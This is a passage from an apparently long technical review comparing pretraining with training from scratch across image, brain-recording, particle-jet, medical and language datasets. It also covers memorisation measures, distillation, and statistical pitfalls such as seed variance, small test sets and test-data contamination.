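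The method works less well on very small datasets. The researchers tried 3 million and 30 million tokens of music, and with 120 billion or more tokens of pretraining, the method helped less or did harm. In a run of 200 billion tokens, even a 0.1% share of the training data means 67 passes over a 3-million-token dataset. Adding the music only during the last 20 billion tokens, at a 1% share, worked better for the 30-million-token dataset, which the model then saw about seven times. The model still saw the 3-million-token dataset 67 times and overfitted badly. Three million tokens of ordinary text is about 12 MB, and Charlet's French datasets are around this size or smaller.

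The researchers used the test loss to decide when to stop fine-tuning and which settings to report, so the final losses for both methods are probably slightly too low. They did not train any model on the target data alone, so the study can't show whether pretraining was better than training from scratch. Specialised pretraining also requires a new pretraining run. The researchers estimate that a specialised model with 1 billion parameters becomes cheaper than a fine-tuned one with 3 billion only after processing about a trillion tokens in use.

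### Telling useful memorisation from copying

A model's ability to reproduce its training text doesn't measure how much it has memorised. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* with an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The English speaker has to memorise more, because the German speaker could have guessed many of the words. In the same way, a model trained from scratch on French would have to memorise more than a model that had already learned French.

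Their measure compares the loss on a passage after training on it with the lowest loss that a model reaches when the passage is left out:

memorisation = (lowest loss without the passage − loss with it) / lowest loss without the passage

If the loss is 0.3 nats with the passage and at best 3 nats without it, the score is 0.9. A passage that the model predicts equally well either way scores 0, even if the model can recite it.

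Ghosh and colleagues applied this to 18 language models, mostly using artificial languages with known grammars. The models had usually memorised some training strings by the time they were best at predicting new ones, so early stopping can't prevent all memorisation. But much of this memorisation was unnecessary. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a model less often on strings it had already learned, it memorised less and often predicted new strings better.

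A simpler check is to compare how often a model can continue training passages and new passages word for word. Morris and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of 64-token sequences. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training sequence correctly. Models trained on large datasets completed training sequences no more often than new ones, so their successes came from general knowledge of the language.

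Both tests can detect copying, but they don't show whether the memorised text helps with anything else. *SoK* defines memorisation as an example's influence on the model's prediction for that same example. Only some memorised examples also influence predictions on test data.

A direct test for the French datasets would be to train one model on all the text and another on the same text without its passages about, for example, beekeeping. If the first model is better only on those passages, it has memorised them. If it is also better on new passages about beekeeping, learning them was useful. Repeating the test with pretrained models would show whether they make better use of the same text than models trained from scratch. Both comparisons would need several runs, because the effect of a few passages could easily be smaller than the random variation between models.

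The new passages also must not contain text from the training set. Morris and colleagues used a web dataset that was already deduplicated, but 1 to 2% of its sequences became duplicates when cut to 64 tokens, so they had to deduplicate it again.

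## How dataset size and model size change the result

On several image datasets, the gain from pretraining shrinks as the target dataset grows, as expected if pretraining matters most when data are scarce. On brain recordings, however, the gain increases with dataset size. Model size matters too, because very small networks often gain nothing from pretraining.

### Image datasets, where the gain shrinks

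In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) trained 16 convolutional networks on 12 image datasets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images. They trained each network on each dataset twice, starting once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones. The pretrained networks scored higher in 189 of the 192 comparisons, but the margin was tiny on Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft. Inception v4, the best network on both, classified 92.7% of the Stanford Cars test photos correctly from scratch and 93.3% with pretraining. On FGVC Aircraft, which has 6,667 training photos in 100 classes, its scores were 88.8% and 89.0%.

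These models score surprisingly high for training from scratch on datasets this small. El-Nouby and colleagues' transformer reached only 35.3% when trained from scratch on the same car dataset, probably because it lacks the built-in structure of a convolutional network.

The labels also matter. ImageNet has more photos of cars than Stanford Cars (12,455 against 8,144), but it has only 10 classes for them, whereas Stanford Cars has 196, based on make, model and year. A network can do well on ImageNet without telling one year's model from the next, so pretraining probably teaches it little about such differences. By contrast, most of the breeds in a dataset of cats and dogs have their own ImageNet classes.

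To isolate the effect of dataset size, Kornblith and colleagues trained Inception v4 on random subsets of each dataset, three at each size. With only a few pictures per class, pretraining helped a lot on every dataset. On many of them the gain shrank quickly as the subsets grew, and on the aircraft photos training from scratch matched pretraining at 1,600 pictures, or 16 per class. He and colleagues found that object detectors trained from scratch needed about 10,000 COCO pictures to match pretrained ones, so the number of pictures needed depends heavily on the task.

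### Training length on 1,901 ornaments

Models trained from scratch also needed time to catch up with pretrained ones. Inception v4 took an average of 444 epochs from scratch, compared with 26 with pretraining, to reach 90% of its best odds of a correct answer, so a short experiment would have made pretraining look much more useful than it was.

Training length may also explain a more recent result on a small dataset. In *Rethinking Pretraining for Specialized Design Data*, Haridis and Zhou (2026) trained networks to recognise which culture an ornament comes from. Their 1,901 pictures come from *The Grammar of Ornament*, an 1857 pattern book, and fall into 19 classes, the smallest with only 12 pictures. They trained convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers for 40 epochs. Each epoch used either one or seven randomly cropped views of every picture. The scores are accuracies averaged across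 the classes.

| Network | Views per epoch | From scratch | With pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 1 | 59.1% | 77.3% | 18.3 |
| 18 layers | 7 | 75.3% | 78.8% | 3.5 |
| 50 layers | 1 | 58.0% | 79.6% | 21.6 |
| 50 layers | 7 | 77.9% | 84.1% | 6.2 |

Haridis and Zhou conclude that sampling many details of each ornament largely makes up for the lack of pretraining, but longer training is a simpler explanation. The networks with one view per epoch also got a new crop each epoch, so using seven views per epoch is almost the same as training seven times longer. If that explains the result, it matches what He and colleagues found on COCO, where a short schedule exaggerated the gain from pretraining.

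Pretrained networks still scored higher after the longer training. The scores had standard deviations of 3 to 9 points, so the remaining gain for the 18-layer network is hard to distinguish from noise, while the larger network's gain of 6.2 points is more convincing.

### Brain recordings, where the gain grows

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Labelled recordings are scarce and vary greatly across people and machines, so EEG seems well suited to pretraining. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces EEG-Arena, a benchmark of 57 tasks such as detecting sleep stages, emotions and imagined movements.

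One study fine-tuned all the weights of ten pretrained models and also trained the same architectures from random weights on the same labels. It repeated this with 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training labels, keeping the validation and test sets unchanged. The average gain from pretraining rose from 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labels to 8.2 with all of them. With 25% or more of the labels, all ten models did better with pretraining.

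This is the opposite of the pattern on the aircraft photos, and it comes from a fairly well matched comparison of ten architectures. Faster learning doesn't seem to fully explain it, because with all the labels, the number of models ahead rose from eight after the first epoch to all ten at the end of training.

### How a constant saving in data can produce both patterns

The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a gain in score is not a measure of how much data pretraining saves. Take an invented task with two equally common classes, so that guessing gives 50%, and suppose that no model can score above 90%. A model trained from scratch on *n* examples scores

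score from scratch = 50 + 40 × *n* / (*n* + 1,000)

Now suppose that pretraining is always worth having five times as many examples. The score is then

score with pretraining = 50 + 40 × 5*n* / (5*n* + 1,000)

| Examples | From scratch | With pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.4% | 51.9% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 53.6% | 63.3% | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 13.3 |
| 10,000 | 86.4% | 89.2% | 2.9 |
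| 100,000 | 89.6% | 89.9% | 0.3 |

The gain in score from pretraining is largest at about 450 examples. With very few examples, the pretrained model and the one trained from scratch are both close to guessing, and with very many, both are close to the best possible score. Someone who tested only datasets of 10 to 1,000 examples would therefore report that the gain grows with more data, and someone who tested 1,000 to 100,000 would report that it shrinks, even though pretraining saves the same proportion of data in both ranges.

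Brain recordings are noisy, so training on 2% of the labels may have left most models near chance. If this explains the small gain, the gain should start to shrink once there are enough labels. It had not started to shrink even with all the labels in the benchmark, so these datasets may be too small to show this decline.

Kornblith and colleagues dealt with a related problem by comparing the odds of a correct answer, meaning the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A rise from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by 1.04, while a rise from 98% to 99% multiplies them by 2.02. This correction is sensible near the top of the scale, but it doesn't remove the growth in the EEG results. If we treat the scores as accuracies, a rise of 8.2 points multiplies the odds by at least 1.39 from any starting score, and a rise of 0.4 points could match that only at scores above 98% or below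 2%.

The change in odds doesn't measure the data saved either. In the invented task, pretraining multiplies the odds by 1.06 with 10 examples and by 1.49 with 100, although in both cases it helps as much as having five times the data.

Measuring the effective data transferred would be a more direct test. In Hernandez and colleagues' Python experiments, this quantity shrank relative to the target dataset as the dataset grew, but on some of Li and colleagues' heart-recording tasks it rose. If brain recordings follow the same pattern as those heart-recording tasks, the rising gain is not just a side effect of the scoring.

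### Whether a few labels are enough

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that pretraining gives a model general knowledge of brain recordings, but that the model needs a minimum number of labels to connect this knowledge to a particular task. With very few labels, the new output layer may never learn to use the pretrained weights properly.

Kornblith and colleagues also froze pretrained image networks and trained only a simple classifier on their output. On datasets with 47 to 800 images in total, this worked as well as fine-tuning the whole network or better. A shortage of labels is therefore not a serious obstacle when the pretrained features already separate the classes. ImageNet pretraining trains a network to separate classes, but most EEG models are pretrained on unlabelled recordings, so their features may need more adjustment.

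The EEG comparison across different amounts of labelled data used only full fine-tuning. Freezing the pretrained layers might have produced a larger gain with 2% of the labels. The number of updates may also matter. If every model trained for the same number of epochs, those with 2% of the labels had about a fiftieth as many updates as those with all the labels.

Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, pretrained transformers on the hospital records of 1.6 million patients. Each record was a sequence of diagnosis and medicine codes, and the models learned without labels by filling in hidden codes. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients to predict whether someone would develop high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease within a year, or start taking one of two medicines.

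The pretrained models generally did better than the same architectures trained from scratch. A new output layer can therefore become useful with a few hundred labels or fewer, even when the pretraining used no labels. The size of the gain is less certain because the models trained from scratch used the same learning rate as the fine-tuned ones, 0.00001. With 100 patients, batches of 8 and at most 20 epochs, they had no more than 260 updates, which is very little training at such a low rate for weights that start out random.

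### When more pretraining data pays off

The size of the target dataset can also change how much further pretraining helps. In *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026) studied jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider. One target task was to identify jets that began with a top quark, a very heavy particle. They pretrained transformers on up to 100 million simulated jets using three methods: sorting jets into ten types, generating new jets, and filling in hidden particles. They tried each method alone and in every combination, for a total of seven pretraining recipes.

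The models had about 100,000, 7 million or 51 million parameters, and the target datasets ranged from 1,000 to 1.2 million jets. Elsharkawy and colleagues trained the from-scratch models more carefully than most researchers do. They chose the learning rate and weight decay for this training separately, used early stopping and ran every setting three times.

The study measured background rejection, which is the number of ordinary jets for each one the model mistakes for a top-quark jet, at a threshold where it catches 30% of real top-quark jets. It pretrained the smallest model on between 100,000 and 100 million jets and fitted a line to background rejection against the logarithm of that number. The slope averaged 182.5 across the seven recipes with 1.2 million target jets, but only 1.4 with 10,000.

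Part of this difference may come from the unit, because background rejection has no fixed upper limit and a model that already rejects many ordinary jets shows a larger absolute gain from the same proportional improvement. But the unit can't explain slopes near or below zero, and for most recipes more pretraining brought no benefit when target data were scarce. With 10,000 target jets, pretraining only on hidden particles had a slope of 83.7, which means the other six recipes averaged about −12.

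The choice of pretraining tasks mattered more than the amount of pretraining in that case. With 10,000 target jets, pretraining on both classification and filling in hidden particles gave the best results at all three model sizes, while with 1.2 million, classification alone was best. Pretraining only on generation never beat training from scratch at this task. Elsharkawy and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining only for their smallest model, and they warn that the pattern may depend on that model's size.

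Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining, using one EEG architecture. Increasing the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings raised the average score by 6.7 percentage points when the test recordings came from people in the training data, and by 4.2 when they came from new people. These tests used all the labels and don't show how much the extra pretraining would have helped with only 2% of them. The results agree with the jet results for large target datasets.

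### Networks too small to benefit

Erhan and colleagues found in 2010 that pretraining harmed small, shallow networks. In *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows* (2025), Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues looked for the size at which this happens in modern image networks. They made two designs for phones and similar devices, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, narrower and shallower in steps, producing 15 networks with 17,000 to 3.6 million parameters, excluding the parts added for object detection.

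Most of the tests used pictures that differed from those in the target dataset, because robustness to such changes is a common reason to pretrain. One test used DomainNet, which has six styles of picture, including photos, paintings and quick drawings. The networks trained on one style and then classified pictures in the others. The table gives the average accuracy of the EfficientNet versions.

| Parameters | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | Gain |
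|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 million | 29.5% | 39.4% | 10.0 |
| 1.45 million | 26.6% | 35.0% | 8.4 |
| 501,000 | 21.6% | 26.0% | 4.4 |
| 219,000 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 0.0 |
| 64,000 | 11.0% | 9.3% | −1.7 |
| 43,000 | 9.3% | 6.8% | −2.5 |
| 17,000 | 5.2% | 3.4% | −1.8 |

The smallest networks trained from scratch scored well above the roughly 0.3% expected from guessing among DomainNet's 345 classes, so near-chance scores can't explain this reversal. The crossover came at a smaller model size for MobileNetV3, which still gained 1.8 points from pretraining at 76,000 parameters and lost only 0.1 at 39,000.

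A likely reason is that small networks learn little in pretraining. The largest EfficientNet in the study classified 67.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, but the smallest classified only 21.0% correctly. The gain on DomainNet also correlated closely with the width of a network's last convolutional layer, which limits how much information reaches the output layer.

Results for object detection were less consistent. In one test, Muralidharan and colleagues trained detectors on colour photos from LLVIP, a surveillance dataset of 12,025 training pairs, and tested them on infrared pictures. They tried ImageNet pretraining both alone and followed by further pretraining on COCO. The table gives the average precision of some of the EfficientNet detectors, with the variation between runs.

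| Parameters | From scratch | ImageNet | ImageNet, then COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501,000 | 25.6 ± 0.6 | 29.9 ± 0.7 | 31.0 ± 0.8 |
| 219,000 | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 24.5 ± 2.0 | 27.5 ± 0.2 |
| 64,000 | 18.7 ± 3.3 | 14.6 ± 1.6 | 18.9 ± 0.6 |
| 28,000 | 19.9 ± 2.0 | 16.2 ± 2.0 | 12.6 ± 1.3 |
| 17,000 | 15.1 ± 6.7 | 15.2 ± 0.8 | 20.4 ± 0.6 |

Pretraining on COCO gave the worst result at 28,000 parameters and the best at 17,000. Nothing about the networks suggests a reason for this, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the variation between runs. If all the runs at one size started from the same pretrained weights, the variation between them doesn't include the effect of chance in pretraining.

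The training settings may also have put the small pretrained networks at a disadvantage. In the detection experiments, the pretrained layers had a tenth of the learning rate used for the same layers in a network trained from scratch. A lower rate helps preserve good weights, but a network that learned little from ImageNet might need to change its weights much more.

In other tests, the limit shifted or disappeared. On infrared pictures from FLIR, another dataset, the gain from ImageNet pretraining became erratic below about 100,000 parameters. When the detectors were tested on people seen from unfamiliar camera positions, there was no clear trend at any size. When they were trained on colour photos from FLIR and tested on colour photos from LLVIP, even the smallest EfficientNet scored 7.1 with ImageNet pretraining and 0.3 from scratch. FLIR has only 4,129 training pictures, about a third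 as many as LLVIP, so the shortage of data may explain why pretraining helped even a tiny network.

In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, Yadav (2026) summarises these results as showing that the advantage is no longer reliable below roughly 100,000 to 220,000 parameters. Yadav's own preregistered experiment tests an extra round of pretraining. Yadav took networks already trained on ordinary photos and trained them on 2,995 photos of six kinds of scene, either directly or after training them on 5,928 computer-generated pictures of such scenes.

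The extra round made no detectable difference to the main model, which had 418,000 parameters, when all the photos were used for training. It did help a 61,000-parameter network, which is below the supposed limit, when only a tenth of the photos (about 270) were used. That network's accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

Yadav leaves the cause open. One possible cause is extra training time, because the additional round of 372 updates lengthened training by about 10% with all the photos but roughly doubled it with a tenth of them.

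### Where extra parameters help

Results on particle jets also differ between very small models and larger ones. In a second task, Elsharkawy and colleagues fine-tuned their models to generate jets, using up to 550,000 examples. The pretrained models in the table had trained on all three pretraining tasks. The errors measure how far the distribution of a property in the generated jets is from that in the test data, so lower numbers are better. For the shape error, the property is a measure of whether a jet looks like two clusters of particles or one.

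| Parameters | Mass error (GeV), from scratch | Mass error, pretrained | Shape error (× 0.01), from scratch | Shape error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.8 ± 1.6 | 12.8 ± 2.5 | 10.9 ± 2.4 | 13.4 ± 3.0 |
| 7 million | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.2 | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| 51 million | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 6.7 ± 1.1 | 1.3 ± 0.2 |

Pretraining more than doubled the smallest model's error in mass. Elsharkawy and colleagues suggest that this model lacked the capacity to adjust to the new jets after learning to generate the old ones. This resembles ossification, which also affected small models with plenty of target data.

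Pretraining cut the shape error of the 51-million-parameter model by about four-fifths. Some of that gain may only reflect faster learning, because every model had 70,000 updates and early tests suggested that the largest ones would have improved with more. Too few updates would also explain why the largest model did worse than the middle-sized one when both were trained from scratch.

In recognising top-quark jets, extra parameters helped most pretrained models much more than those trained from scratch. With the full target dataset, the slope of background rejection against the logarithm of model size was 340.2 after pretraining on both classification and generation. The slope was 67.2 for models trained from scratch, which showed hardly any consistent trend. Larger models also transferred more in Hernandez and colleagues' Python experiments.

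A lower pretraining loss doesn't always lead to a better result on the target task, though. Aratake and colleagues pretrained their medical models at five sizes:

| Parameters | Pretraining time (hours) | Loss on hidden codes and ages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 14.4 | 8.22 |
| 4.7 million | 25.0 | 7.88 |
| 11 million | 53.9 | 6.10 |
| 32 million | 107.3 | 5.93 |
| 101 million | 232.2 | 5.74 |

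The loss fell at every step. The two largest models were best at predicting disease, but the 11-million-parameter model was best at predicting new medicines, and the extra 178 hours of pretraining for the largest model brought no improvement there. The researchers attribute this to prescriptions following simpler rules than the onset of disease, since doctors prescribe largely according to guidelines. On all four tasks, the best pretrained model also beat LightGBM, a popular decision-tree method that needs no pretraining.

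Chen and colleagues found that larger versions of existing EEG models often did no better than smaller ones. This is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the published models they compared also differ in architecture, pretraining data and training method.

### Distillation in place of pretraining

Someone who needs a small network with an unusual architecture probably can't download pretrained weights for it. Farhat and Chen (2024), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of Distillation as an Alternative to Pre-Training*, propose starting the small network from random weights and distilling a large pretrained one, the teacher, into it. Their loss adds a third part to the two that Weytjens and Weber used:

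loss = error on the true labels + mismatch with the teacher's class scores + mismatch with the teacher's features

To calculate the last part, they convert each network's description of a picture into a vector of length 1. The loss is lower when the two networks' vectors for the same picture are close together and when each network's vectors for different pictures are far apart. Because this calculation uses only the final descriptions, the two networks can have completely different architectures.

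Their small network was MobileNetV2, which has over 2 million parameters. One of their teachers was a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. For three of the datasets, they also added pictures from Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the better of two amounts of generated pictures.

| Dataset | From scratch | Distilled | Distilled, with generated pictures | Pretrained, only output layer trained |
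|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 92.7 | – | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.4 | 75.8 | – | 52.1 |
| Birds | 58.2 | 67.5 | – | 65.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 57.8 | 67.1 | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| Everyday objects | 81.1 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| Textures | 44.5 | 52.7 | 60.2 | 62.3 |

Farhat and Chen report beating pretraining in four of six comparisons. Their baseline was weak, however, because they froze the pretrained network and trained only its output layer. Even training from scratch beat that baseline by about 20 points on both CIFAR datasets. Kornblith and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network beat training a simple classifier on frozen features in 179 of 192 cases. With full fine-tuning, pretraining might well have won on birds and indoor scenes too.

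The improvement over ordinary training from scratch is more convincing. Without any generated images, distillation added between 3 and 9 points on five of the six datasets. Weytjens and Weber had less success with business processes, perhaps because pretraining gave their teachers little information that a small network couldn't learn from the event log. In the image experiments, the teacher scored 66.0% on textures, over 20 points more than the small network trained from scratch. Distillation also helped on CIFAR-100, where the teacher scored only 53.7%, so a more accurate teacher is not essential.

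By their estimate, the method can cut training time by up to 94% compared with pretraining the small network. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to pretrain the teacher and the image generator, which is reasonable if both are free to download. But generating two extra pictures for every real one in the indoor-scene dataset took almost 37 hours on a single graphics processor.

Distillation is a practical way to avoid pretraining a small model, but it still relies on a pretrained teacher, so it gives no reason to think that the target dataset alone is enough. MobileNetV2 is also about ten times larger than the networks for which pretraining stopped helping, and it is still unknown whether a good teacher would help those smaller networks.

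### Which pattern held in which setting

| Setting | What varied | Result | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft photos (Kornblith and colleagues) | Target data | Gain shrank to nothing at 1,600 photos | Three subsets per size |
| Ornaments (Haridis and Zhou) | Views of each picture | Gain fell from 18–22 points to 3–6 | More views also meant longer training |
| Brain recordings (Chen and colleagues) | Target labels | Gain grew from 0.4 to 8.2 points | Scores may have been near chance with few labels |
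| Recognising top-quark jets (Elsharkawy and colleagues) | Pretraining data | More helped with 1.2 million target jets, but hardly with 10,000 | Smallest model only |
| Generating jets (Elsharkawy and colleagues) | Model size | Pretraining mostly harmed the 100,000-parameter model and helped larger ones if it included generation | Largest models may have needed longer training |
| Small image networks (Muralidharan and colleagues) | Model size | Gain became unreliable below roughly 100,000 to 220,000 parameters | Limit varied between tests |
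| Scene photos (Yadav) | Target data | Extra pretraining helped a 61,000-parameter network only when photos were scarce | Extra pretraining also meant longer training |
| Medical records (Aratake and colleagues) | Model size | Best size was 11 million parameters for medicines and 32 or 101 million for diseases | One database |
| Small image datasets (Farhat and Chen) | Distillation or pretraining | Distillation usually beat training from scratch | Weak pretrained baseline |

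## Why the benefit of pretraining is hard to measure

Almost every comparison so far has come with a caution about tuning, noise or scoring. The pretraining gain is the difference between two scores, each with its own errors, so a gain of a few points can easily be smaller than the measurement error. Some errors are random and shrink with more runs or more test examples. Others, such as those caused by tuning one model badly, bias the result in the same direction every time, so repeating the experiment makes the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

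### Unequal tuning and training time

Settings that suit fine-tuning often leave a network trained from scratch undertrained. On COCO, for example, pretraining gave a gain of 3.5 points under a short schedule, but the gain disappeared with longer training.

Yadav tested an extra round of pretraining on computer-generated scenes and found another case in an earlier study of the same method, in which Bird and colleagues reported an average gain of 7.15 points. But they fine-tuned for 50 epochs without the extra pretraining and only 10 with it. They also averaged over 12 networks, whose added layer had between 2 and 4,096 units. With two units, the network without extra pretraining scored 18.7%, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six classes. Over the six widths from 8 to 256 units, the average gain was only 1.6 points. Yadav chose this range before running any experiments,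 although Bird and colleagues' figures were already public.

Identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison either. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) describes an attempt to train several forecasting models further at one learning rate, at which a model called Moirai got worse on unseen data with every epoch. The researchers instead gave each model the largest of three rates that passed a test on separate data. When comparing starting weights, the equivalent is to give both networks the same number of attempts at finding good settings and to train each until its validation score stops improving.

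### How much results vary by chance

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the initial weights of a new output layer and the order of the training examples. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned a 340-million-parameter version of BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds. The new output layer held 0.0006% of the parameters.

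| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation between runs | Best earlier BERT score | Best of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 62.1 | 67.6 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

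On MRPC, the best fine-tuning run beat the published scores of three newer models. Comparing the best of many fine-tuning runs with a single run from scratch could therefore show a gain from pretraining where none exists. The best scores also depend partly on luck with the validation examples, and RTE has only 277 of them.

Much of the variation came from runs that learned nothing and did about as well as always giving the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that these runs failed because they made too few updates, not because the datasets were small, as many researchers had thought. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 25 seeds. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they kept the 1,000 examples but made as many updates as on the full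 datasets, almost none failed. For the largest dataset, matching the number of updates took more than 300 passes over the same examples. The models still scored lower than with all the data.

Part of the problem was a step missing from the standard recipe for fine-tuning BERT. The full version of Adam multiplies the learning rate at update *t* by

√(1 − 0.999^*t*) / (1 − 0.9^*t*)

Adam's bias correction multiplies each update by a factor that, with the default settings, is 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth, and then rises towards 1. Without the correction, the early updates can be more than six times as large. Mosbach and colleagues restored it and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 25 seeds.

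| Recipe | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 3 epochs | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Corrected, 20 epochs | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

With the standard recipe, a comparison on RTE would have underestimated the benefit of pretraining by about 16 points. Even with the better recipe, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because runs with the same training loss performed differently on new examples.

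Later work has found similar variation. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation over five seeds was 4.3 points on one version of RTE but only about 0.3 points on QQP, a much larger dataset. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had an accuracy of 69.7% on one dataset in *Persuasion Index* (2026), with a standard deviation of 13.9 points over ten seeds. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, to reason in Greek, changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or training recipe. The share of the reasoning written in Greek stayed the same across all three seeds, so some measures are less noisy than others.

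Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't capture the randomness from pretraining, because a downloaded model comes from a single pretraining run. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) separates the two sources of randomness for a DNA model by fine-tuning one pretrained model with three seeds and also repeating the pretraining three times. Few people can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model, so most conclusions apply to one set of pretrained weights rather than to pretraining in general.

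Held-out loss usually varies much less from run to run than accuracy does. When Kim and colleagues trained five 300-million-parameter models from scratch on 200 million tokens, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.008 nats. On his blog, Giles Thomas (2026) reports changes to a GPT-2-style model that lowered its loss by 0.013 to 0.09. If his runs vary as much as Kim and colleagues' did, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.008 × √2, or about 0.01. Chance could then easily explain the smallest improvement but not the largest.

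### Small test sets

The test examples are themselves a random sample. If a model has a true accuracy of *p*, its score on *n* independent examples has a standard error of

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 80% accuracy on 200 examples, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

Now suppose that two models, each with an accuracy of about 80%, take separate tests of *n* examples. Their variances add, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.32 / *n*). For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. With a true difference of 2 points,

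0.02 = 2.8 × √(0.32 / *n*)

*n* = 2.8² × 0.32 / 0.02² ≈ 6,300

Each model therefore needs about 6,300 test examples, which is more than many small datasets contain.

Testing both models on the same examples is more efficient because the examples that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let *b* be the share of examples that only the pretrained model gets right, and *c* the share that only the other model gets right. The difference in accuracy is *b* − *c*, and

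*n* = 2.8² × (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / (*b* − *c*)²

| Examples that only one model gets right | Test examples needed to detect a 2-point difference |
|---|---|
| 32% (unrelated errors) | 6,300 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 5% | 970 |

McNemar's test, which *Persuasion Index* uses, counts only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 20 such examples in a test set of 200, a 2-point lead in accuracy means that one model is right on 12 of them and the other on 8. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. To be significant at the 5% level, the split would have to be at least 15 to 5, which is a 5-point lead.

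Comparing two models on the same test examples helps less when their predictions vary from one training run to the next. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, two runs of the same model gave the same answer on only 72% of RTE examples on average. If a pretrained model and one trained from scratch also disagreed on 28% of examples, detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy would still take about 5,500 test examples.

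Larger test sets don't remove the variation between runs. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports results for small object-detection datasets with three seeds each. The standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score. It was among the highest for the dataset with the most test images (500) and lowest for the one with the fewest (34). The formula for test examples also works for runs, with the variance between seeds in place of *p*(1 − *p*). Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 29 runs of each model at the 2.7-point standard deviation that remained on RTE, and about three at the 0.8 points on MRPC.

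When a dataset is too small to spare 2,000 test examples, K-fold validation can use every example for testing once. Yadav split 2,995 photos into ten parts of about 300, so a single photo could change the score on one part by 0.33 points. Yadav used the same splits for every model and compared the scores split by split. Because the ten training sets overlap heavily, an ordinary significance test would exaggerate the certainty, so Yadav used a corrected one.

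### Test data in the pretraining data

The near-zero test losses in Charlet's French experiment probably came from an overlap or a programming error in one small project. An overlap between the test set and the pretraining data is harder to notice, and it can inflate only the pretrained model's score.

*NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) includes an audit of the pretraining data of brain-recording models. One published version of the BIOT model had trained, with labels, on 20 of the 24 folders in a test collection. Those folders held 88.6% of the test data. The audit distinguishes this from the legitimate advantage of pretraining on other recordings of the same kind. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in a model for tables, whose pretraining data included all 753 rows of one test dataset, along with the answers.

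The amount by which contamination raises a score is harder to establish. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) re-examines existing benchmarks. In one, the best pretrained forecaster had an advantage of only 0.3% to 14% on datasets absent from its pretraining data. In another, the pretrained model Chronos had trained on the Spanish energy data, and its error on that data was 40% lower than that of the best model without pretraining. The datasets differ, so contamination may not explain the whole difference between these results.

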